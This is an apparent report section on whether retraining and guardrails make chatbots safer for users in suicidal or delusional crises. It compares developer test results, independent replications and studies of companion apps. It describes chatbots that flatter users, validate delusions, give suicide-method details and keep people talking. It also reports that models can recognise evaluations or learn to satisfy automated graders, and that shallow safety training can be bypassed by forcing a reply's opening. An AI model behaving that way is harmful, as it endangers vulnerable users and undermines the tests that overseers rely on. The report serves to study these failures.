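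## Does retraining change how the model behaves in a crisis?

A hotline message or an alert doesn't change the chatbot's own replies. The critics assume that retraining can improve those replies a great deal. Since October 2025, developers have published a fair amount of evidence that it can, nearly all of it from their own tests.

### How developers retrain a model for crises

OpenAI started its October 2025 update by writing guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each one describes a kind of sensitive conversation and defines ideal and undesirable replies. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that harms the user's relationships, obligations or well-being.

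More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI retrain its model. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated replies from different models. A developer can train a model to imitate ideal replies, or it can let the model write its own and reward the ones that a grader scores highly. OpenAI says it "post-trained" the model but doesn't say how. It then tested the retrained model on conversations it had picked because they were likely to go wrong.

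In OpenAI's published example of the behavior it wants from training, a frightened user writes, after many earlier messages, that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts, offers a grounding exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. It ends by asking the user to say more, so even this intended response keeps the conversation going.

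OpenAI has also changed what it rewards in training when a request is risky. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to decide whether to answer or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which it describes as answers that are as helpful as possible within safety limits, such as partial or general answers. For example, a user who asks how dangerous the medicine in her cupboard is may be a worried parent or someone thinking of suicide. A safe completion could tell her whom to call if anyone has taken too much, ask whether she is all right, and leave out how much would be dangerous.

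Retraining could use a reward that multiplies a safety score by a usefulness score, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer would score 0 × 0.9 = 0, a bare refusal perhaps 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a careful, partial answer 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The model would learn to prefer the careful answer. But a partial answer leaves more room for error than a refusal, and Adam Raine's parents want hard refusals for questions about suicide methods.

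### OpenAI's October 2025 results

The table compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15, 2025, with the one that replaced it on October 3. The first two columns of scores come from the card OpenAI published with the update and show the share of replies that were acceptable under its policies. The last column comes from the GPT-5.1 card, which OpenAI published about two weeks after the first card and which includes scores for the same two models.

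| Test | August model | October model | Fall in unacceptable replies | Same models in the November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 25.1% and 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | 68.8% and 98.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% | 89.3% and 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% | 85.8% and 94.3% |

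The gains on delusions and emotional reliance are very large and appear in both cards, but the gain on self-harm intent disappeared in November. Neither card explains why. OpenAI may have changed the test conversations or the grader.

The choice of conversations probably exaggerates the gains, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose a model fails in 10% of conversations, and its developer collects 100 of those failures as a test. A new model that also fails 10% of the time, but in different conversations, would pass about 90 of the 100 despite being no safer overall.

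Other language models did the grading, and clinicians found a smaller improvement than those models did. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% fewer undesired ones than from GPT-4o in mental health conversations, 52% fewer for self-harm and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. Comparing the new model with GPT-4o should have made the improvement look larger, since OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The clinicians may have rated harder conversations. But OpenAI also uses the same guides to train the model and to score it, so the model may have learned to write replies that the automated grader rates higher than a psychiatrist would.

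Estimates from real use don't rely on hand-picked conversations. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies fell by 65% for both mental health and self-harm, and by 80% for emotional reliance. It was introducing other safeguards for self-harm at the same time, so retraining may not be the only cause of the self-harm decline.

If harm falls in proportion to bad replies, these figures imply that *r*, the share of harm that retraining prevents, is between 0.4 and 0.8. Guardrails that stop 90% of the harm that follows a recognizable sign would match the lower figure if 44% of all harm followed such a sign, and the higher figure if 89% did. Harm may not fall in proportion, however, because the remaining bad replies could go mostly to the people who are most ill.

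In late September, OpenAI's router had begun sending distressed users to GPT-5-thinking, a reasoning model. In the November card, that model scored 46.6% on the mental health test, about half the score of the retrained fast model. On this test, at least, targeted training helped far more than the ability to reason.

### Claude's ability to recover

Anthropic ran its tests without Claude's system prompt, so the results better reflect the effects of training. The table shows results for models from late 2025 and for Opus 4.1, an earlier model. A dash means Anthropic gives no figure.

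| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% | – |
| Recovery midway through a mental health conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% | – |
| Recovery midway through a possibly sycophantic conversation | – | 16.5% | 10% | 37% |

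A developer who tested only single messages would have seen little wrong with Opus 4.1 and little progress since. The longer conversations show both.

In the recovery tests, Anthropic had a newer model take over partway through real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly. The newer model treats the older replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder than starting well. Opus 4.5 still changed course in 91% of the conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. This is good evidence that retraining can improve more than a model's first replies.

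The sycophancy results are much worse. Some of the low scores may reflect the test, since Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with bad replies, and some of those conversations may have needed little correction. But Anthropic also sees significant room for improvement. In separate simulated conversations, the newer models did better, scoring 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A model can evidently flatter much less when it starts a conversation and still rarely correct one that has already gone wrong, even though a user who has spent weeks building a theory with a chatbot needs that correction.

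### An outside replication

The most detailed outside results for successive GPT-5 models come from Stamatis and colleagues, who repeated four published safety tests on the model behind Ash and on six general-purpose models. One test uses prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had examined OpenAI's safe completions. Ten prompts concern suicide and self-harm, and ten concern eating disorders. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times per model, and a language model judged whether the replies were potentially harmful and whether they pushed the user to continue. The researchers then told the model that the request was for a presentation and judged its next reply.

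| Model | Harmful, self-harm | Harmful, eating disorders | Harmful, self-harm "for a presentation" | Pushes to continue, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 23% | 90% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 10% | 1.3% |

If these figures are right, two newer models were worse than GPT-5. OpenAI's own tests partly support the direction of this change. The rate of unacceptable replies about self-harm instructions rose from 2.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 to 5.0% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 improved on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had scored lower.

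The sizes of the changes are much less certain. A thousand runs of ten prompts give a precise result for those ten prompts only. The rise from 12% to 44% could come from GPT-5.1 always answering three more of them harmfully. In another of the four tests, one question accounted for 81 of the 82 direct answers that GPT-5.1 gave to the six riskiest questions about suicide in 600 runs.

The results also depend on what counts as a failure. All these models scored close to 100% on the other two tests, which look for unsafe answers to plainly dangerous requests and to requests disguised over several messages. Many of the follow-ups may have been harmless, since an offer to help find a therapist also continues the conversation. Still, GPT-5.2 pushed the user to continue in 90% of its replies to prompts about self-harm, which is some evidence that OpenAI's models learned to keep people talking.

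Stamatis and colleagues tested the models through the API, with no system prompt, classifier or banner. This is the right way to test a model's own disposition, but it doesn't show what a ChatGPT user would have seen. They left reasoning effort at its default, so if that default differs between versions, some of the apparent regression could come from the setting. OpenAI's October retraining was of GPT-5 Instant, while the GPT-5 in this test had a reasoning setting, so it was probably a different model. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of whether the October update worked.

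Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker and a fifth received some funding from it, which is a good reason to be careful about Ash's low scores. This conflict of interest matters less for the comparison among OpenAI's models, because Ash's maker gains nothing obvious from GPT-5.1 looking worse than GPT-5.

### Gains that later versions lose

OpenAI's next update reversed part of the October gain. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. Unacceptable replies doubled on the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on the emotional reliance test, from 1.4% to 5.5%, though OpenAI calls both regressions slight. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 Instant "more conversational", which may have contributed, since Anthropic describes a similar trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

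A test with fixed conversations can miss a regression. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, almost the same as its predecessor's 93.7%. The regression on self-harm described earlier showed up only in the simulated conversations, which adapt to the chatbot's replies. According to the same card, acceptable replies to teenagers about eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%. About one reply in five was still unacceptable, though the test cases were deliberately difficult.

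OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests, measured mainly by the rate of safe completions. The most relevant tests are conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran these with and without notes about earlier risk, and reports significant gains on every set. If those gains are real, the model itself became better at recognizing gradual danger, even without the notes.

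### Why long conversations weaken the training

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that parts of its models' safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly names a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its training.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the training didn't weaken, because they contain more replies. If each reply is acceptable with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in *n* is

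1 − *p*ⁿ.

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each reply right, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 39% after 50 replies and 63% after 100. If it has a 99.9% chance, the figure is about 5% after 50 replies. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the true figures would be lower.

OpenAI's admission describes a worse problem, in which the hundredth reply is more likely to be bad than the first. The conversation itself may be the cause, because a model's next reply depends on all the text before it, and after many hours most of that text is the user's beliefs and the chatbot's sympathetic answers. If a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said, each agreement makes the next one more likely.

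Plotting the rate of bad replies against their position in the conversation would separate the two effects. OpenAI published such a chart with the October update, for people who repeatedly ask for suicide or self-harm instructions. The new model was safer than its predecessor and stayed safer for longer. The announcement has no such chart for delusions or isolation, although these failures seem to build up over time.

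OpenAI's fixed mental health tests typically start from long conversations that have already gone badly. The October model still gave an acceptable reply about 94% of the time. But each test covers only one new reply, so the results don't show whether the model would keep replying acceptably if the user argued with it for another week.

### Training that reaches only the first words

Some AI researchers think safety training is shallow in another sense, because it mainly changes how a reply begins. A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a conversation *x* is

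P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Training could change any of these factors. To see which ones it did change, researchers compare the trained model at each position with the base model, which has learned only from general text. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give each possible next token. It is zero when the models agree. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with finding that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens. A model may have learned little more than to open with a refusal. If someone forces the reply to begin differently, the model continues much as it would have without safety training.

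*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why a model learns more from the first words of a refusal than from the rest. When a model trains on an example, each token changes it roughly in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. A base model rarely opens with a refusal, so the first words change it a lot. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model would continue it, so the later words change it little. The paper suggests training models to break off a harmful reply at any point.

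Two other studies make the problem look more tractable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal that a reply is unsafe persists as it writes, even if the words don't reflect it. Inserting the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn partway through a reply brings out this signal, so that a simple test on the model's internal state can detect it. In a product, this test would be an external guardrail, but it would depend on what the model had learned in training.

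*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation, commit to a decision, and then reply. The changes from training are spread across the assessment and are largest near the decision, rather than concentrated in the opening words of a refusal. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, which shows that the decision influenced the reply.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a person in crisis. Much of the research concerns harmful requests and attackers who force the model to start its reply with certain words, which a ChatGPT user normally can't do. The model also gets another chance to start its reply well with each new message, so shallow training in this sense doesn't directly explain why safety weakens over hundreds of messages.

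Harmful validation may be a more serious case, because good and bad replies can start the same way. If a user writes that nobody would miss her, a chatbot may begin "That sounds incredibly lonely" and then either encourage her to call her sister or agree that her sister wouldn't understand. Training that improved only the opening would not change which of these follows. Researchers could check by giving the old and retrained models the same sympathetic opening and comparing how they continue.

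### Changed disposition or learned test answers?

A model can score well on safety tests because it has become less inclined to agree with people, or because it has learned to recognize the kind of conversation the tests use. Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

People who had no part in training the model should write some of the test conversations. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. For Astra, half the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of training. But OpenAI admitted that its tests of malicious instructions for GPT-5.2 used the same data source as the training, so they couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks. The October 2025 card doesn't specify whether its crisis tests also shared a source with the training data.

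A less agreeable model should also be franker about ordinary subjects, such as a poor business plan or an implausible medical invention. If it pushes back only when a user mentions voices or aircraft, it has learned only a rule about psychosis, and it would do little to help the entrepreneur who allegedly came to believe he had cured sleep apnea.

Astra's card warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, partly because models can detect when they are being evaluated. OpenAI tracks how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded. The warning concerns tests of whether the model stays within its authorized limits, but a model could also recognize a crisis test if the simulated suicidal user's messages read like a script.

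A real change in crisis behavior should last through later training. Results for GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this behavior can get worse when a developer makes other changes.

The drop in bad replies in real use is the best evidence that the model's disposition has changed, since ordinary users don't write like test designers. But OpenAI made this estimate itself. Results from tests and real use can also disagree, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a short live trial can easily miss an increase in bad replies because they are so rare. A better check would be to have independent clinicians rate how the old and new models continue the same real conversations, with users' permission and without knowing which model wrote which reply.

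So far, the evidence suggests that retraining changes how the model behaves, not just how well it does on tests, particularly for delusions and emotional reliance. The evidence is less convincing for self-harm, where the older model already did fairly well and the measured gain depended on the version of the test.

### Retiring GPT-4o

Retraining protects only people who use the retrained model. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but restored it for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Many users had become attached to GPT-4o, and Altman said some had told him that nobody had ever supported them before.

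The users who went back to GPT-4o may have been among those most affected by its agreeable manner. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a suit by the family of Austin Gordon, who was 40. They allege that he stopped using ChatGPT for several days after the switch to GPT-5 because it seemed cold. When GPT-4o returned, he told it he felt he had "lost something". It allegedly replied that it had felt the break too, and that GPT-5 didn't love him as it did. He later died by suicide. If the account is accurate, a better-behaved model was already available, and bringing back GPT-4o undid its benefit for him.

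OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, it is about 900,000 people. Since September 2025, OpenAI had been routing some of their sensitive messages to other models, but GPT-4o answered the rest of their messages.

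For ChatGPT users, retiring GPT-4o is the most complete fix for its particular faults. It needs no classifier, and long conversations can't bring back the old tendencies because ChatGPT no longer runs the model. But other companies could still build chatbots on GPT-4o through the API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends in January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT.

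A new model may have the same tendency as the one it replaces. OpenAI directed GPT-4o's users to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A safety test at the default settings wouldn't show how these models respond to a delusional user who has turned the warmth up.

The successors are soon replaced too. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while it was already introducing GPT-6.2 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*), and some users again complained that the new model was worse. Scores for GPT-5.6 are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 will answer someone in crisis, so OpenAI has to rerun the long-conversation tests for each new version.

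## What do comparisons of finished products show?

Most of the developers' tests examine a model on its own, but a person in crisis uses a finished product, which may add a persona, a system prompt and several filters to the model. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested several such products on the same simulated crises, using a test they call MIRROR-Eval. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

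### How MIRROR-Eval works

The researchers tested four general chatbots (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3), the companion app Replika, and three characters on the companion app Character.AI (Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader), for a total of eight configurations. They used the public versions of the products, so each company's own safeguards were presumably active.

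A language model played six users whose profiles drew on Singaporean research into suicide: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. It played each user at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of user, stage and configuration, 960 in all.

GPT-5.4 then labelled every reply, using a list of nine harmful and seven protective behaviors. The harmful ones include agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, presenting the chatbot as better than human company, and giving information about methods. Sympathy alone doesn't count as agreement. One reply can receive several labels.

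### Three tiers

| Product | Average harmful flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags, suicidal thoughts | Average flags, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 17.4 | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 15.9 | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, Therapist | 15.1 | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
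| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

A few of the stage figures are sums of the study's counts for each type of flag. For Gemini and Claude, these sums are slightly higher than the overall averages.

Liao and colleagues put the companion apps and Grok in a high-harm tier, Gemini in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude in a clearly safer tier. The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation. The general chatbots averaged 5.0, or about 2.7 without Grok.

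Even so, 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations and 46.7% of Claude's contained at least one flag. But each conversation has 20 replies, and Claude averaged 1.4 flags per conversation, so at most 7% of its replies had a flag. For GPT-5.5, the figure is at most about 10%. These are mostly isolated lapses, whereas Character.AI's three characters averaged about 15 to 17 flags per conversation, sometimes with several in one reply.

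The totals also count mild and dangerous lapses equally. Claude had the fewest flags, but about seven of them, across 60 planning conversations, were for information about methods. GPT-5.5 had no flags of that kind, so someone who cares most about harmful information might rank it first.

Referrals differed even more than the flags did. The general chatbots directed users to crisis services in 82.9% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 96.7% of those about suicide planning, compared with 5.4% and 17.9% for the companion apps. These figures may leave out some help, since GPT-5.4 labelled the chatbots' replies and may not have been given banners that appeared elsewhere on the screen.

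### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better once the user had a plan, while Grok and all the companion configurations did worse. Grok had five or more flags in 65% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and in every conversation about planning.

The kind of harm also changed. In the companion apps, flags for glorifying suicide, helping with a plan or giving information about methods rose from fewer than 0.5 per conversation to about 4.6. Of their 240 planning conversations, 170 contained at least one such flag. When the simulated widow told Replika that she was about to act on her plan, it replied warmly, as if wishing her good night.

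GPT-5.5 may have improved because an explicit plan is easier to recognize than a vague wish to die. Its training could have helped it recognize the danger, or a classifier could have triggered a safeguard. Its flags at the earlier stage are more informative, because about three quarters were for presenting itself as a substitute for other people and almost none were for agreeing with harmful beliefs. Presenting itself as a substitute was also the most common flag for Claude, Gemini and Grok at that stage. The general chatbots have therefore made the least progress on isolation, one of the two failures that are hardest for a filter to detect.

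The share of conversations in which the chatbot fully recognized the risk fell at the planning stage for several products, from 100% to 76.7% for Claude and from 100% to 70% for Grok. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a conversation doesn't count as fully recognized if the chatbot misses even one statement of a plan, and milder conversations contain few such statements.

The change also depended on the user. Across the companion apps, flags per conversation rose from 11.2 to 29.2 for the widow but fell from 14.2 to 8.9 for the 26-year-old woman. A study with a different set of six users might have found a larger or smaller average change.

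### Three characters on one model

The Character.AI results come closest to changing one part of a product at a time, because all three characters ran on the app's default model. The characters differed less in safety than their names suggest. The Bully Cheerleader shamed users with suicidal thoughts 4.6 times per conversation, while the Best Friend almost never did. But at the planning stage, the Best Friend had the most flags of any configuration and agreed with harmful beliefs twice as often as the Bully. Its warmth made it more dangerous because it was also warm about users' plans.

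The Therapist had the highest proportion of conversations with five or more flags. It responded with contempt when one man first mentioned suicidal thoughts. A user who expects professional help from a character with that name may take such a reply more seriously.

A character's description is text that the model reads, much like a system prompt. In this test, that text strongly affected the kind of harm, but none of the three descriptions made the product safe. That could be because of the model or because of other instructions that Character.AI gives all its characters. The researchers didn't test the model without a character, which would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

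*Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares models with and without an assigned persona, though on general safety questions rather than crises. At first, the personas made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the dialogues went on, the models with personas refused more harmful requests and behaved more like the models without them. If the same happens in crises, a persona is most harmful early in a conversation, but the Character.AI conversations show no sign of such a recovery.

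### How far to trust the flags

Six experts reviewed the definitions GPT-5.4 used, but they didn't check its labels. Two of them disagreed with the definition of substituting for professional care, which the researchers later revised. Substituting for professional care was the companion apps' most common flag at the planning stage, at 5.8 per conversation, but leaving it out hardly changes the tiers. The companion apps would still have 12 to 16 flags per planning conversation, Grok about 10, and the others 3 or fewer.

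A model can also apply a sensible definition badly. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a Llama model acting as judge marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource, though all 65 already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. It also gave the same verdicts each time they repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is accurate. GPT-5.4 may be a better judge, but only a comparison with clinicians' labels would show that. Because OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 might have an advantage when GPT-5.4 is the judge, though not enough to put it ahead of Claude.

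The simulated users all have Singaporean backgrounds, and some of their messages use Singlish, the local variety of English. A model trained mainly on American text might misread some of these messages. Each product's 120 conversations are ten repeats of 12 situations, so the results are much better evidence about those situations than about users in general.

MIRROR-Eval's 20-turn conversations are also short. Pilot conversations mostly settled into a pattern by about turn 15, but the conversations in the lawsuits went on for months. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves later in a long conversation. MIRROR-Eval tests much more than a first reply, but a product that does well in its test could still do badly by turn 200.

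The data come from May to July 2026, and some of the products have changed since. GPT-5.5 may have changed during the test, because OpenAI reported a large improvement in the model's replies about self-harm that June.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) gives some independent support for the results on companion apps. It simulated vulnerable users on Replika and Character.AI. Replika often mirrored or affirmed what simulated users with an eating disorder wrote. Of the replies that did so, 36.2% were harmful when the user voiced a harmful belief and 74.3% when the user stated an intention to act. Simulated users with anxiety received fewer harmful replies. In MIRROR-Eval, too, Replika's replies became more harmful as the danger grew.

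### Guardrail or disposition?

The ranking can't show whether guardrails or dispositions made the safer products safer, because the products differ in many ways at once. Claude might do well because of its training, because Anthropic's system prompt gives guidance on sensitive conversations, or both. Grok might do badly because xAI trained it differently or because it has weaker safeguards. Liao and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

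Poor detection can't be Grok's main problem, because the model fully recognized the risk in 85% of conversations and still had five or more flags in 82.5%. In one reply, it listed two crisis lines and told the 13-year-old that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. A better classifier would not help much if the model kept answering this way.

Filters and banners probably don't explain the safer tier either. A filter can block a reply and a banner can appear beside one, but neither can produce a good reply. Claude and GPT-5.5 both asked the 13-year-old about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in their first replies. That behavior must come from training or instructions, unless a router had switched her to another model.

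In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter interrupted only at turn 18, after the simulated user had discussed his plan at length. The conversation then resumed, and in the next turn the chatbot elaborated on the plan. As in the Raine case, the system apparently detected something but did too little about it. Ending the conversation or switching to a safer model would have prevented that reply, so the failure reflects a weak guardrail, not necessarily a problem with guardrails in general.

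On balance, MIRROR-Eval favors the critics' view that what the model writes matters more than the guardrails around it. But developers can reply that a system prompt is a guardrail that also shapes what the model writes.

### Changing one part at a time

To find out which part of a product makes it safer, researchers have to change one part and keep the rest the same. Few studies seem to have done this in crisis conversations, and most of those are small.

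*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested an added guardrail on Character.AI. Every three turns, a second system checks the conversation for distress and distorted thinking and advises the character on how to continue. GPT-4o played patients who filled in a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, before and after each conversation. A rise of five points or more counts as clinically significant.

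With a domineering character called Alex Volkov, the share of simulated patients who got significantly worse fell from 9.4% to zero after the researchers added the guardrail. With another character, Possessive Demon, it fell from 4.2% to zero. But the researchers had chosen these two characters for their high rates in an earlier round (29.2% and 8.3%). Alex Volkov's rate had already dropped about 20 points between rounds without a guardrail, about twice the drop that the guardrail appeared to cause. The counts were also tiny, since in a round of 24 conversations, like the earlier one, 4.2% is one conversation.

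Qiu and colleagues tested the guardrail only for depression, although the characters did worst on delusions. In the earlier round, the simulated patients' delusion scores rose in more than 90% of conversations. Showing that the guardrail reduced that share would have been better evidence against the critics, who say that guardrails don't remove a chatbot's tendency to validate users.

*H2HTalk* (2025) compares a companion chatbot with and without a safety module, in 33 high-risk scenarios with 150 interactions. With the module, 0.7% of replies were harmful, compared with 7.1% without it, while language-quality scores barely changed. Without the module, the chatbot tended to dismiss suicidal thoughts and change the subject. The proportional drop is large, but it amounts to only about ten replies if each version had 150 interactions.

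Stamatis and colleagues tested GPT-5 on plainly dangerous requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, with and without a system prompt that emphasized safety. All 2,000 answers in each condition were safe. Because the model needed no prompt to answer these requests safely, the result doesn't show whether a prompt would help in a harder conversation.

HumaneBench, a test of 15 models in 800 everyday situations that affect well-being, gives a more useful comparison of instructions. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, most models did better when told to protect the user. Two-thirds turned harmful when told to disregard well-being, and only four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, continued to behave safely. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, notes that most behaved safely by default. So a system prompt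 can greatly change a model's behavior, but how much depends on the model's training. Most of the situations were not crises, so the effect might be smaller or larger for a suicidal user.

A classifier can also help even when it is wrong about half the time. In the medical conversations tested in *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), adding a classifier's safety labels reduced unsafe replies at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%, although the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 48.5% by then.

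*The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead tests a change to a model's activations, the internal values it produces as it processes text. Some patterns in these values correspond to the model's usual persona as a helpful assistant, and the researchers limited how far the activations could move away from that persona. In one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, the unmodified model presented itself as an isolated user's only companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the limit in place, it gently suggested contact with other people. The method does not change the model's weights, so it counts as a guardrail in this report, but it does act on the disposition that the critics want to change. The evidence on emotionally vulnerable users comes from individual conversations, so it does not show how often the method helps them.

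The strongest of these results for guardrails comes from Sword's two-stage system, which brought two very different models to almost the same rate of proper responses in simulated crises. But Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer than the same developers' models without the apps' safeguards. The two results are compatible if a well-designed guardrail can help a great deal and the apps didn't have one.

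Researchers could test this with the four general chatbots in MIRROR-Eval by running the same simulated users through the developers' APIs and comparing the flags. If Claude's average stayed near 1.4 without its system prompt and filters, its training would explain most of its advantage over Grok. If the average rose to Grok's level, the guardrails would explain most of it. Liao and colleagues have released their code and dataset for research, so this test should be fairly easy to run. The companion app companies might have to run it themselves, because outsiders can't turn off the apps' instructions and filters.

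## Do the layers fail together?

An external guardrail adds little if it mostly catches conversations that the chatbot would have handled well. The developers' case for layers therefore depends on whether the safeguards miss different people.

### The Swiss cheese model

Safety specialists often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, an image Reason (2000) used in *Human error* to explain accidents in medicine and other high-technology fields. Some slices are equipment, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening and closing, and harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. In a chatbot, the trained model, the crisis classifier and the parental alert would each be a slice.

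*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews the many objections to the Swiss cheese model. Some critics find it too vague to use because it doesn't specify what counts as a slice or a hole in a real organization. Erik Hollnagel objects that it treats an accident as a line of causes. His point fits chatbots well, since a delusion that a user and a chatbot build up together is more like a loop than a line. Nancy Leveson, a researcher in software safety, objects, among other things, that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Reason replied that he had never intended it as a scientific model.

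Some of his earlier diagrams were more detailed, and one from 1993 has a separate path for management decisions that directly weaken the barriers. In 1997 he also noted that the productive and protective parts of a system are often hard to tell apart, because a pilot, for example, is both. A language model is an extreme case, since the weights that produce a harmful reply are also one of the main barriers against it.

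### How much a shared weakness costs

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of users in crisis, and the chatbot on its own responds badly to 10% of them. If the two fail independently, both fail for 1% of these users (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that 5% of users defeat both layers for the same reason, perhaps because they never say anything explicit. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses another 5 of the remaining 95 users in every 100. The share that both miss is

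0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 5.3%.

In general, if each of *n* layers misses a share *m* of cases, and a share *s* defeats all of them for a common reason, the share that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × [(*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)]ⁿ.

| Layers, each missing 10% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 5% of cases defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

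Adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the combined failure rate below 5%. Roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so the difference between a 1% and a 5.3% failure rate is about 58,000 people a week.

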